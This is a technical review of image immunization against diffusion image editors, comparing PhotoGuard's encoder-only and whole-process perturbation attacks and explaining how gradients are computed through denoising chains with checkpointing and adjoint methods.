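# Whole-process and encoder-only attacks on diffusion image editors: cost, strength and transfer

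## How diffusion editors process a photograph and how a perturbation disturbs them

Image immunization means adding a small, nearly invisible perturbation to a picture before sharing it, so that AI editors fail when someone tries to alter it. These editors are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, guided by a written prompt. Anyone can download one and use it to place a stranger in a scene that never happened. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues proposed immunization in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) to make this misuse harder. They conceded that nobody can eliminate this misuse, since a forger can still work by hand in Photoshop.

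Researchers call these perturbations "attacks" because the technique comes from earlier work on fooling neural networks, though the attacker here is the person protecting the picture. PhotoGuard, by Salman and colleagues, has two versions. The encoder attack disrupts only the editor's initial encoding of the picture, while the whole-process attack targets the finished edit and takes far more computation. Whether the extra computation makes the protection stronger, or helps it work on editors other than the one used to compute it, depends on what an editor does with a photograph.

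### From photograph to latent and back

Most of these editors are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. For example, a user might supply a 512-by-512-pixel photograph of two men watching a tennis match and the prompt "two men in a wedding". A neural network called the encoder, $\mathcal{E}$, first compresses the photograph $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$. Widely used encoders shrink each side eightfold, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), so this latent has 64 by 64 positions with several numbers at each. The compression saves computation because most of the bits in a digital picture describe detail that people barely notice, and a model that operates directly on pixels spends much of its computation on that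 detail.

The editor then mixes the latent with random Gaussian noise $n$:

$$z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t n$$

Here $t$ is the noise level. As $t$ rises, $a_t$ shrinks and $b_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the picture remains. A second network, the denoiser, takes the noisy latent, the noise level and the prompt, and estimates the noise as $\hat n$. Its developers train it by adding known noise $n$ to the latents of many pictures and reducing the squared error $\|n - \hat n\|^2$.

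Rearranging the mixing formula turns the noise estimate into a guess at the clean latent, $\hat z_0 = (z_t - b_t \hat n)/a_t$. At high noise levels this guess is poor, so the editor moves only a little way towards it. The DDIM sampler, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) presented in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, does so by putting slightly less noise back onto the guess:

$$z_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\hat z_0 + b_{t-1}\hat n$$

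The denoiser then runs again on the result, and this repeats until the noise level reaches zero. This sequence of calls is the denoising chain, and each call needs the output of the one before. A third network, the decoder, then turns the last latent into the edited picture in a single pass.

A text encoder converts the words of the prompt into vectors. On every call to the denoiser, its cross-attention layers mix information from those vectors into each position of the latent, weighting each word by how well it matches that position.

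Most editors also use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step, the denoiser runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the editor exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The 100-step chain that Salman and colleagues used with the open model Stable Diffusion v1.5 therefore requires 200 denoiser evaluations.

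### How the source picture enters

A text-to-image model starts denoising from pure noise. An editor also takes a photograph as input, and a perturbation added to that photograph can affect only the computations that use it.

Image-to-image editing starts from the photograph. In the method introduced in *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), the editor adds noise to the picture up to some intermediate level, then denoises from there. More noise gives a more realistic result that resembles the source less. For reasonable inputs, Meng and colleagues found that starting between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way to full noise worked well. A latent editor of this kind uses the photograph only once, to set the starting latent. If a perturbation shifts the encoder's output by $\Delta$, the starting latent shifts by $a_t\Delta$, with random noise on top. The picture's own content shrinks by the same factor,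 so the perturbation keeps its size relative to that content, but the added noise can obscure both.

Other editors consult the source picture at every step. In inpainting, the user marks a region to change and the editor must preserve the rest. *DeltaDeno* (2025) gives a common recipe, in which the editor overwrites the area outside the mask $M$ after each step with the source latent at the matching noise level:

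$$z_{t-1} = M \odot \tilde z_{t-1} + (1-M)\odot z^{\text{src}}_{t-1}$$

In the wedding example, Salman and colleagues protected only the men's heads from editing and let the model repaint everything else.

InstructPix2Pix follows commands such as "make it afternoon" and doesn't use a mask. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) built it by adding input channels to Stable Diffusion's denoiser and training it on more than 450,000 generated before-and-after pairs. At every step, the denoiser receives the source latent through those channels with no noise added, so it also receives any perturbation at full strength. The model applies guidance separately to the picture and the instruction, which takes three denoiser evaluations per step: one with neither input, one with the picture alone, and one with both.

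The remaining route is deterministic inversion. DDIM sampling can be deterministic, so an editor can run it backwards from the photograph to a noise latent that would regenerate the photograph, then forwards under a new prompt. The backward run is approximate because each step needs a noise estimate for a latent that the editor has not yet computed, so the editor uses the estimate for the current latent instead. The errors grow under classifier-free guidance, where *MDP* (2023) describes the reconstructions as unsatisfactory, and variants such as null-text inversion are designed to correct them. A perturbation in the photograph passes through the encoder and then through the denoiser in both the backward and forward runs. In *DIA*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2025) write the inverted latent as the sum of a scaled-down copy of the source and the accumulated outputs of the denoiser, and a perturbation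 can act on either part.

### Flow-matching editors

Stable Diffusion 3 and many later models use rectified flow, which replaces the noising formula with a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + tn$. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $v = n - z_0$, and $z_t - t\hat v$ gives an estimate of the clean latent. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a curved path takes many steps to follow accurately, while a perfectly straight one would take a single step. The paper compares 61 training formulations by average rank, where lower is better. With five sampling steps, the best rectified flow variant ranked 1.25, against 4.25 for the older noise-predicting formulation. With 50 steps, the gap narrowed to 1.50 against 2.75. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a transformer as its denoiser instead of the older convolutional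 network. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes rectified flow as the general choice among current advanced models. These models still use an encoder, repeated denoiser calls and a decoder, so both kinds of attack still have components to target.

### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to make a neural network produce a wrong output. The classic example is an image classifier that mislabels a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the most any pixel value may change. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a budget of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 levels in either direction.

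Within that budget the protector looks for the $\delta$ that minimises some loss $L$, for instance the distance between the picture's latent and the latent of a plain grey image. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out for attacks on classifiers. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, takes a step of fixed size $\alpha$ in the helpful direction, and clips the result to the budget:

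$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

A further clip keeps $x+\delta$ within the valid range of pixel values. When the attack maximises a quantity, the minus sign before $\alpha$ becomes a plus.

For example, a pixel might have an original red value of 120, with $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$. If earlier iterations have raised it by 15 levels and the gradient there is now −0.003, the negative sign means that raising the value further lowers the loss, so the step takes the change from 15 to 17. The $\varepsilon$ clip then reduces the change to 16, giving a new value of 136. A gradient of −3 would have produced the same step, because this form of PGD uses only the sign. If the original red value had been 250, a change of 16 would have given 266, and the range clip would have cut it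 to 255, leaving a change of 5.

Such small changes have a large effect because PGD coordinates them. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values. If the loss responded linearly and equally strongly to each of them, moving every value by the full budget in the direction that helps the attack would change the loss about 1,500 times as much as uniform random noise of the same maximum size typically does, because random changes mostly cancel out. Real encoders are not linear, so the figure is only an illustration, but random noise also had little effect in experiments. Salman and colleagues added random noise as strong as their perturbations and found the resulting edits almost identical to those of the clean picture.

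Papers use different budgets, which matters when comparing their results. Salman and colleagues ran 200 iterations with a budget of 16/255, which they considered too small for the eye to notice. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255. In its tests, larger budgets distorted the protected picture more visibly and added little protection.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A white-box test applies the perturbation to the model used to compute it, and a black-box test applies it to a different model. Even in the white-box case, the protector cannot know which instruction a forger will type or which random noise the editor will draw. Gu and colleagues therefore optimise each perturbation with one instruction, then test it with that instruction and five others, using random seeds not used in the optimisation.

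### How researchers score protection

Researchers usually test a perturbation by editing the clean and protected pictures with the same prompt and random seed, then measuring how much the two edits differ. They share the seed because different noise would change the edit even without a perturbation. Salman and colleagues first searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean picture, then reused it on the protected one, so that a bad result could not come from an unlucky seed.

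| Metric | What it compares in the two edits | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Average squared difference between pixels, in decibels | Lower |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | Lower |
| VIFp | Visual information shared by the two pictures | Lower |
| FSIM | Edges and similar low-level features | Lower |
| LPIPS | Distance between the features a neural network extracts | Higher |

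The same metrics can measure how visible a perturbation is by comparing the protected picture with the clean one before any editing. In this comparison greater similarity is better, whereas after editing a greater difference is better. In tests by Gu and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3, protected pictures had a PSNR of 31.7 to 35.4 decibels against their originals.

A PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of a tenth of the full brightness range. Random noise alone produces about that much difference between edits. The average PSNR with random noise was 19.2 decibels in the experiments of Salman and colleagues, and in those of Gu and colleagues it was 20.8 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 19.8 on InstructPix2Pix. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without the random-noise score from the same experiment.

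CLIP similarity measures how closely an edit matches its prompt. CLIP is a model that maps pictures and texts to vectors in a common space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the edit's vector and the prompt's. A low score suggests that the edit does not show what the forger asked for. A high score is weaker evidence that it does, because, as Hong and colleagues caution, badly distorted pictures can still score well if their subject is recognisable.

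None of the five similarity metrics takes the prompt into account, so they cannot show whether an edit still follows it. Many different images can satisfy the same prompt, and a perturbation may only move the editor from one to another. When Salman and colleagues applied the encoder attack to the tennis photograph, the edit changed and gained visible artefacts, but it still showed two men in wedding suits and might well have satisfied a forger.

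Gu and colleagues' results help show how often this happens, because they also report an immunization success rate, the share of protected edits that two judge models both rate as ignoring the instruction or as badly degraded. On Stable Diffusion 3, two protection methods called AdvDM and MIST changed the edits by nearly the same amount, with PSNRs of 13.5 and 14.1 and LPIPS values of 0.54 and 0.53, but their success rates were 84% and 56%. A third method, SDS, changed the edits much less than MIST did, with a PSNR of 17.9, but had a higher success rate of 64%.

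## The two objectives: matching a latent or matching a finished picture

PhotoGuard's two attacks both use projected gradient descent. The encoder attack moves the picture's latent towards a target that the protector picks in advance, and the whole-process attack does the same with the finished edit.

### The encoder attack

Salman and colleagues define the encoder attack as the perturbation

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

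Here $z_{\text{targ}}$ is the target latent, such as that of a plain grey image, and $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Stable Diffusion's latent has four numbers at each position, so for a 512 by 512 picture the loss is a sum of 16,384 squared differences.

The algorithm encodes the target image once and starts with $\delta = 0$. It then repeats these operations 200 times:

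1. Encode the current protected picture.
2. Compute the squared distance between its latent and the target latent.
3. Pass the gradient of that distance back through the encoder to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the distance, and clip the total change to 16/255.

A pixel value can go from no change to the full budget in eight iterations, so most of the 200 iterations adjust the pattern. The attack doesn't use the denoiser, the decoder or the prompt.

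Read literally, the published pseudocode would break the budget. Its last line subtracts $\delta$ from a picture that earlier iterations have already changed, while $\delta$ itself keeps accumulating. If the gradient at some pixel stays positive, $\delta$ there grows to 2, 4, 6 and then 8 brightness levels. The picture has by then changed by 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 levels, which is already over the limit of 16, and after eight iterations it has changed by 72. The standard form subtracts $\delta$ from the original picture $x$ each time:

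$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_{\text{im}}} L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big), \qquad x_{\text{im}} \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}(x - \delta,\,0,\,1)$$

Here $x_{\text{im}}$ is the protected picture. This is the same update as in the previous section, with the sign of $\delta$ reversed. The pseudocode for the whole-process attack has the same last line and needs the same correction.

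The slip seems to be confined to the printed version. Salman and colleagues' Hugging Face demo of the encoder attack clips every update to a band around the original picture. The demo also differs from the paper in smaller ways. It starts from a random perturbation instead of zero, and its step size shrinks steadily to about a hundredth of its first value. It minimises the distance between latents instead of the squared distance, but this changes nothing because the gradient has the same sign.

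### The whole-process attack

The second objective replaces the encoder with the entire editor, $f$, and the target latent with a target picture:

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

Each iteration now runs the editor on the current protected picture and compares the result with the target, pixel by pixel. The gradient travels back through the decoder, the denoiser calls and the encoder to the protected picture's pixels. Salman and colleagues use the same budget, step size and number of iterations as for the encoder attack.

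They did the extra work because they expected an editor to keep following the prompt after an encoder attack, as it did when it put the two tennis spectators in wedding suits. They wanted a perturbation that would make the editor ignore the prompt as well, and in their whole-process version of the same example, no wedding suits appear.

A little notation shows why the two attacks could differ in this way. In a latent editor, the photograph affects the new content only through the encoder. If $g$ stands for everything after the encoder, $c$ for the prompt and $n$ for the random noise, then

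$$f(x) = g(\mathcal{E}(x),\,c,\,n)$$

Suppose an encoder attack succeeded perfectly, so that the picture's latent equalled that of a grey image. The editor's output would be $g(z_{\text{targ}}, c, n)$, the same as if the forger had given it the grey image with the same prompt. The original photograph would not influence the result for any prompt. But the editor can still draw two men in a wedding from a grey image if the prompt is "two men in a wedding".

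In a whole-process attack, the protector looks for a latent from which $g$ produces a grey picture despite the prompt. The perturbation still acts only through the encoder, so whole-process and encoder-only attacks choose from the same set of latents, those that a small change to the photograph can reach. The whole-process attack uses its additional computation to find a more damaging latent in that set. An encoder-only attack could do equally well if the protector knew which latent to target.

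Salman and colleagues support their claim about the prompt mainly with example pictures. They judged the whole-process edits less realistic than the encoder-attack edits, both for the wedding and for a prompt that places a man in a metro. They also found that CLIP similarity between edits and prompts fell after immunization, but they report this only for the whole-process attack, so they have no numerical evidence that the encoder attack preserves more of the prompt's influence. The whole-process attack did change the edits more on their similarity metrics, but those metrics ignore the prompt.

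Whether the whole-process attack justifies its extra computation also depends on the kind of editing. For image-to-image editing, Salman and colleagues used the encoder attack alone, and it stopped Stable Diffusion from producing a realistic black cow from a photograph of a white one. In the notes to their public code, they recommend the whole-process attack "especially against image inpainting", and they supply a whole-process example only for inpainting. This makes sense for the wedding picture, where the editor keeps only the men's heads and generates everything else from the prompt.

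### What the protector has to assume

The formula $f(x+\delta)$ hides the editor's other inputs: the prompt, the random noise and, for inpainting, the mask. Salman and colleagues list none of these among the inputs to their whole-process algorithm. Gu and colleagues include the instruction and the sampling randomness in their own formula for the edit, which makes the difficulty easier to see. With the mask $M$ added, the protector minimises

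$$\|f(x+\delta;\,c_0,\,M_0,\,n_0) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

for an assumed prompt $c_0$, mask $M_0$ and noise $n_0$. The forger later runs $f(x+\delta;\,c_1,\,M_1,\,n_1)$. Nothing in the objective guarantees that a perturbation which turns the first edit grey will do the same to the second. An encoder attack involves no such guess about the prompt or the noise, because neither affects the latent.

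One way to handle the unknown prompt is to optimise with an empty one. Son, Lee and Woo (2024), in *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression*, considered this for their DDD attack, which needs less computation and disturbs the denoiser's internal activations. They expected an empty prompt to carry a bias towards the model's training data, so they fitted a text embedding to each photograph instead. This helped only slightly, raising the LPIPS distance between clean and protected edits on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.489 with the empty prompt to 0.499. For DDD, at least, a protector loses little by not guessing the prompt. The result may not carry over to a whole-process attack, which aims to overcome the prompt's effect on the finished picture.

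With the settings that Salman and colleagues chose, the editor draws fresh noise at the start and between denoising steps, so the gradient from a single run is partly specific to those draws. A protector can average the gradients from several runs before each update, but the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of runs. Son and colleagues average seven gradients per update in DDD.

The mask matters because an inpainting editor discards the pixels it is going to repaint, along with any perturbation in them. If the protector assumes a forger will keep a whole face and the forger keeps only half of it, half of the perturbation on the face disappears. *Distraction is All You Need* (2024) describes PhotoGuard's protection against inpainting as unstable because the method doesn't restrict where the perturbation goes. Son and colleagues likewise conclude that PhotoGuard and DDD need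 to depend less on the position of the mask.

The encoder attack partly shares this problem. In the demo by Salman and colleagues, the user marks the parts of the picture to keep, and the code blanks out the rest at every iteration and optimises the latent of what remains. The perturbation is therefore tailored to one mask, although it doesn't depend on the prompt.

A forger can also choose how much of the original to keep inside the repainted region. At a strength of 1.0, the editor starts that region from pure noise, while at 0.8 some of the original content remains. Son and colleagues tested strengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and found PhotoGuard's disruption weak on some images at 0.8. A protector who optimises for one strength is also guessing which strength the forger will use.

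### A four-step chain in place of a hundred steps

Salman and colleagues could not run the whole-process attack as they had defined it, because backpropagating through the full denoising chain required more memory than their largest GPU had, a 40 GB A100. They instead backpropagated through "only a few steps" and reported that the perturbations still worked.

Son and colleagues put the number at four. The optimisation runs four denoising steps, decodes the resulting latent and compares the picture with the target. If $f_k$ denotes the editor with $k$ denoising steps, the protector minimises

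$$\|f_4(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

and hopes that the perturbation will also disrupt $f_{100}$, the editor that Salman and colleagues used for their tests. With classifier-free guidance, the short chain takes eight denoiser evaluations instead of 200. Both chains use the same encoder, denoiser and decoder, which gives some reason to expect the effect to carry over. But the short chain covers the same range of noise levels in far larger jumps, so its intermediate latents and its final picture differ from those of the long chain.

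In a "whole-process" attack, the gradient runs from the finished picture back to the input pixels through every component of the editor, but in practice it passes through far fewer denoising steps than the forger uses. Salman and colleagues' results show that a perturbation made with this shortened process can disrupt a full-length edit. They don't show how much using fewer steps weakens the protection, because there was no full-length attack for comparison.

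Other papers describe or reproduce the attack differently. *Distraction is All You Need* overstates what Salman and colleagues did when it criticises PhotoGuard for backpropagating through the entire diffusion process. *Immune2V* (2026), which protects photographs against models that turn them into videos, uses a version of the attack with ten denoising steps. Its full task involves 17 video frames, but memory limits restricted the PhotoGuard comparison to one frame.

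The constraint on the perturbation varies too. Son and colleagues write PhotoGuard's constraint as $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, which caps the perturbation's overall size but lets some pixels change more than others. Salman and colleagues' published settings cap the change to each pixel value separately. A paper that reports a score for PhotoGuard's whole-process attack may therefore have used a different chain length or type of constraint from the original.

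### Choosing a target

Salman and colleagues suggest a grey image as the target for either attack, or random noise for the whole-process attack. Public code for the encoder attack uses a wider range of targets and settings. The table compares the paper with two Hugging Face demos, one hosted by its authors and an unofficial one that adapts their code. Both demos store pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, so the table converts their budgets and step sizes to brightness levels out of 255.

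| Version | Target | Budget | First step | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Latent of a grey image | 16 | 2 | 200 |
| Authors' demo, inpainting | Latent of a grey test image | 15.3 | 1.3 | 200 |
| Unofficial demo, image-to-image | A latent of all zeros | 7.7 | 2.6 | 100 |
| Unofficial demo, inpainting | Latent of an unrelated photograph | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1,000 |

Son and colleagues object to fixed targets in general. The attack can do no more once the loss reaches zero, and they see little guarantee that it will have caused enough disruption by then. This objection is weak for a whole-process attack with a grey target, because a loss of zero would mean the forger gets a blank grey image.

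Their practical objection is more serious. Few targeted versions of their own attack succeeded, and success depended on carefully tuned text prompts. They think small changes to a limited number of pixels give too little control to steer many internal states of the model to a single point. A grey finished picture is also a hard target, because the editor must produce it from a photograph that still looks normal and a prompt that describes something else.

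The alternative is to maximise distance from a reference instead of minimising distance to a target. DDD maximises the distance from activations that represent the original photograph. Gu and colleagues start from an objective that maximises the difference between the protected edit and the clean edit, then approximate it with less computation. Such an objective needs no target and has no built-in stopping point. But it shares the weakness of the similarity metrics, since it can reward a perturbation that replaces one convincing wedding with another. A grey target avoids this problem because a picture close to plain grey can't show a wedding.

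A target can also be useful even if the edited image never matches it. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a single perturbation for use on any photograph. It is trained to make the denoiser's cross-attention layers respond as they would to a picture of a chosen concept, such as "tiger". The edits don't perfectly resemble the target, but Lee and colleagues report that disrupting the original content is usually enough to stop a faithful edit.

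### Two meanings of "diffusion attack"

Salman and colleagues call their second method the "diffusion attack". Later papers often shorten the names of the two methods. Gu and colleagues write PhotoGuard-E and PhotoGuard-D, while Lee and colleagues use EA and DA. PhotoGuard-D and DA both refer to the attack on the finished picture.

Elsewhere, "diffusion attack" can mean any attack on the denoiser's noise estimate. The method AdvDM is an early example. It adjusts the perturbation to maximise the denoiser's own training loss on the protected picture:

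$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\|n - \hat n(z_t, t)\|_2^2, \qquad z_t = a_t\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + b_t n$$

Hong and colleagues describe noise-prediction attacks as attacking "the diffusion process directly", a phrase that also fits PhotoGuard's whole-process attack. But each noise estimate in a noise-prediction attack takes a single denoising step, so the attack doesn't differentiate through a chain of steps or compare a finished picture with a target. A paper can therefore report that its "diffusion attack" is fast, or that it protects poorly, without having tested a whole-process attack. Readers can tell which kind a paper tested from the loss function, which contains the editor's decoded output in a whole-process attack and only $n$ and $\hat n$ in a noise-prediction attack.

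## What differentiating through the denoising chain requires

Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a full-length edit because the software, by default, stores the intermediate results of every denoiser call until it has computed the gradient back to the picture's pixels. Other ways of computing the gradient need far less memory but are slower or less accurate.

### The gradient as a product

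In image-to-image editing, the photograph affects only the starting latent, so the editor is a simple chain of functions:

$$f = \mathcal{D}\circ S_1\circ S_2\circ\cdots\circ S_T\circ N\circ\mathcal{E}$$

Reading from the right, $\mathcal{E}$ encodes the picture, $N$ mixes in noise, $S_T$ to $S_1$ are the denoising steps in the order they run, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder. If $x$ is the protected picture and $y = f(x)$ the finished edit, the chain rule gives

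$$\nabla_x L = J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}\,J_N^{\top}\,J_{S_T}^{\top}\cdots J_{S_1}^{\top}\,J_{\mathcal{D}}^{\top}\,\nabla_y L$$

Each $J$ is a Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output of one stage with respect to every input of that stage. The software multiplies from the right, starting with the gradient at the finished picture, so it always multiplies by the encoder's Jacobian last.

Both attacks compute their gradient by multiplying the encoder's transposed Jacobian, $J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}$, by a list of 16,384 numbers, one for each number in the latent, giving the direction in which the latent should move. The encoder attack's gradient is $J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}\cdot 2(\mathcal{E}(x)-z_{\text{targ}})$, so it finds this list with a subtraction. The whole-process attack finds it by running the editor forwards and then backwards, which accounts for all its extra computation. Hong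 and colleagues write the gradient for their attack on deterministic inversion in the same form, with the encoder's Jacobian at the end.

The software needs only the product of each stage's Jacobian with the list of numbers arriving from the stage after it. An ordinary backward pass through the stage computes this vector-Jacobian product directly, without building the full table. A single denoising step's Jacobian would have 16,384 × 16,384 entries and take up 1 GiB as 32-bit numbers, and the encoder's would take up 48 GiB.

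The DDIM formula shows what a step's Jacobian contains. Substituting the estimate of the clean latent into the update and differentiating gives

$$J_{S_t} = \frac{a_{t-1}}{a_t}\,I + \Big(b_{t-1}-\frac{a_{t-1}b_t}{a_t}\Big)\frac{\partial \hat n}{\partial z_t}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term rescales the latent and needs no network. If it were the only term, the factors would cancel along the chain. The noising stage multiplies by $a_T$, the steps multiply by $a_{T-1}/a_T$, then $a_{T-2}/a_{T-1}$ and so on, and the total is $a_0 = 1$. A shift in the encoder's output would then reach the decoder unchanged. Whatever else happens to the perturbation comes from the second term, which contains the denoiser's derivative, and this is the expensive part to compute.

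### When the picture enters at every step

InstructPix2Pix gives the source latent to the denoiser at every step, so the photograph reaches the output by many routes. Let $u = \mathcal{E}(x)$ be the source latent, so that each step computes $z_{t-1} = S_t(z_t, u)$, and let $\lambda_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_t$. The backward pass starts from $\lambda_0 = J_{\mathcal{D}}^{\top}\nabla_y L$ and repeats

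$$\lambda_t = \Big(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial z_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t-1}$$

while adding up what each step contributes:

$$\nabla_x L = J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial u}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t-1}$$

The gradient is now a sum of one contribution per step, multiplied by the encoder's Jacobian as before. The contribution from the last step to run, $S_1$, passes through only the decoder, while the contribution from the first, $S_T$, also passes through the other $T-1$ denoising steps. If the editor also builds its starting latent from the photograph, the sum gains the term $a_T\lambda_T$.

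For the inpainting recipe that overwrites the preserved area after each step, step $t$ contributes $a_{t-1}(1-M)\odot\lambda_{t-1}$ to the gradient. The last step's term captures only how the preserved area of the final latent affects the loss. The photograph influences the repainted area through earlier steps, when the denoiser is still fitting new content around the preserved area. A protector who wants to spoil the repainted area must therefore differentiate through at least some of the denoiser calls.

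Code can miss these routes without raising an error. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu) examined attacks on diffusion-based purification, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then denoises it to remove adversarial perturbations before the picture is classified. These attacks also have to differentiate through a denoising chain. Some purifiers start from pure noise and use the input picture only to guide each step, much as InstructPix2Pix does. The paper found that basic memory-saving code follows the chain of latents but misses the guidance routes, which made these defences look stronger than they were. The same mistake in an immunization experiment would make the whole-process attack look weaker than it is.

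### Storing everything

Differentiating a network layer generally requires values from the forward pass, such as the layer's inputs, which are called activations when stored. The simplest approach stores the activations of all $T$ steps, so memory use grows in proportion to $T$.

Most of the memory goes to activations inside the denoiser, which has many layers with many channels each. The latents take almost no space. A latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers takes 64 KiB in 32-bit form, so 100 of them take 6.25 MiB. In *FlowGrad*, Liu, Wu and colleagues could differentiate directly through fewer than four steps on a 12 GB GPU.

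### Storing latents and recomputing the rest

Gradient checkpointing stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) divide a network's $n$ layers into $k$ segments and store only each segment's output. During the backward pass, they rerun one segment at a time and keep its activations just long enough to differentiate it. Memory is proportional to $k + n/k$, which is smallest when $k = \sqrt n$. For 100 equal layers, this takes about 20 units of memory instead of 100, but requires one extra forward pass.

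The square-root rule assumes that a stored output takes about as much memory as a layer's activations. In a denoising chain, the output of a step is a tiny latent, so it pays to store every one. If a latent takes $m$ bytes, one step's activations take $A$ bytes and each segment has $s$ steps, the total is

$$\frac{T}{s}\,m + sA$$

and the best segment length is $s = \sqrt{Tm/A}$. If one step's activations took 1 GiB, for example, a segment longer than one step would save memory only in chains of more than 16,384 steps.

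Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, do exactly this when they train Stable Diffusion to produce pictures that score well on some measure. They store the input latent of each of 50 denoising steps and recompute the denoiser's activations during the backward pass. Liu and colleagues' step-by-step vector-Jacobian products amount to the same method, and Hong and colleagues use them in their attack. The procedure is:

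1. Run the editor without storing activations, and save the latent before each step.
2. Compare the finished picture with the target, and pass the gradient back through the decoder.
3. Take the saved latent for the last step, rerun that step with activations stored, and compute its vector-Jacobian product.
4. Discard the activations and repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the encoder.

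Checkpointing gives the exact gradient, apart from rounding. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) likewise describes it as having no effect on a model's accuracy. The 40 GB limit that Salman and colleagues met therefore applied to storing everything at once. With checkpointing, a 100-step chain needs only slightly more memory than a one-step chain, but each iteration still needs 100 steps' worth of computation.

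Recomputation has to repeat the original run. Kassis and colleagues found earlier attack code that called the denoiser at slightly different noise levels in the two passes, because a widely used solver library had rounded the time values. Repeating the random noise matters less in a plain chain. Noise added after a step changes the next latent but doesn't depend on the picture, so its derivative with respect to the picture is zero. If the code has saved every latent, it can compute each step's Jacobian correctly without the original noise. If it recomputes several steps from one saved latent, new noise would lead to different latents and a wrong gradient.

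### Solving a second equation backwards

Adjoint methods avoid storing even the latents. They treat deterministic sampling as a differential equation, $dz/dt = s(z,t)$, of which the denoising steps are a numerical approximation. The gradient $\lambda(t)$ of the loss with respect to the latent at time $t$ then follows its own equation:

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda$$

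*AdjointDPM* (Pan, Liew and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finished latent and solves two equations back towards the noise, one to recover the earlier latents and the other to compute the gradient at each of them. Memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps.

As with deterministic inversion, a numerical solver doesn't retrace its path exactly, so the method evaluates the derivatives at slightly wrong latents. Even with the right latents, solving the second equation in finite steps may not give the exact gradient of the forger's finite-step sampler.

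Pan and colleagues reduce the error by solving the linear part of the equation exactly and approximating only the part that contains the denoiser. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, this lowered FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, from 9.50 to 4.36 with 10 denoiser evaluations. The lower FID shows that sampling became more accurate, which is only indirect evidence that the gradients did too. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) also reports numerical errors in the ordinary adjoint method and uses a different type of solver to reduce them.

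The method extends to samplers that add random noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tested this version on a simple example whose exact gradient is known, and the computed gradient closely matched it when the solver took small steps. Small steps require many denoiser calls, so a protector who uses a four-step chain to save time can't count on this accuracy.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured how much the errors matter to an attacker. They attacked DiffPure, the purifier from the 2022 paper, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The classifier labelled 74.4% of the attacked pictures correctly when the attack used adjoint gradients, but only 46.8% when it used direct backpropagation through a shorter chain that removed the same total amount of noise. They also attacked SODEF, a defence that doesn't use a diffusion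 model. The classifier's accuracy on attacked pictures was 53.7% without SODEF. Adding SODEF appeared to raise it to 57.8% under adjoint gradients, but under exact gradients it was 49.3%, lower than with no defence.

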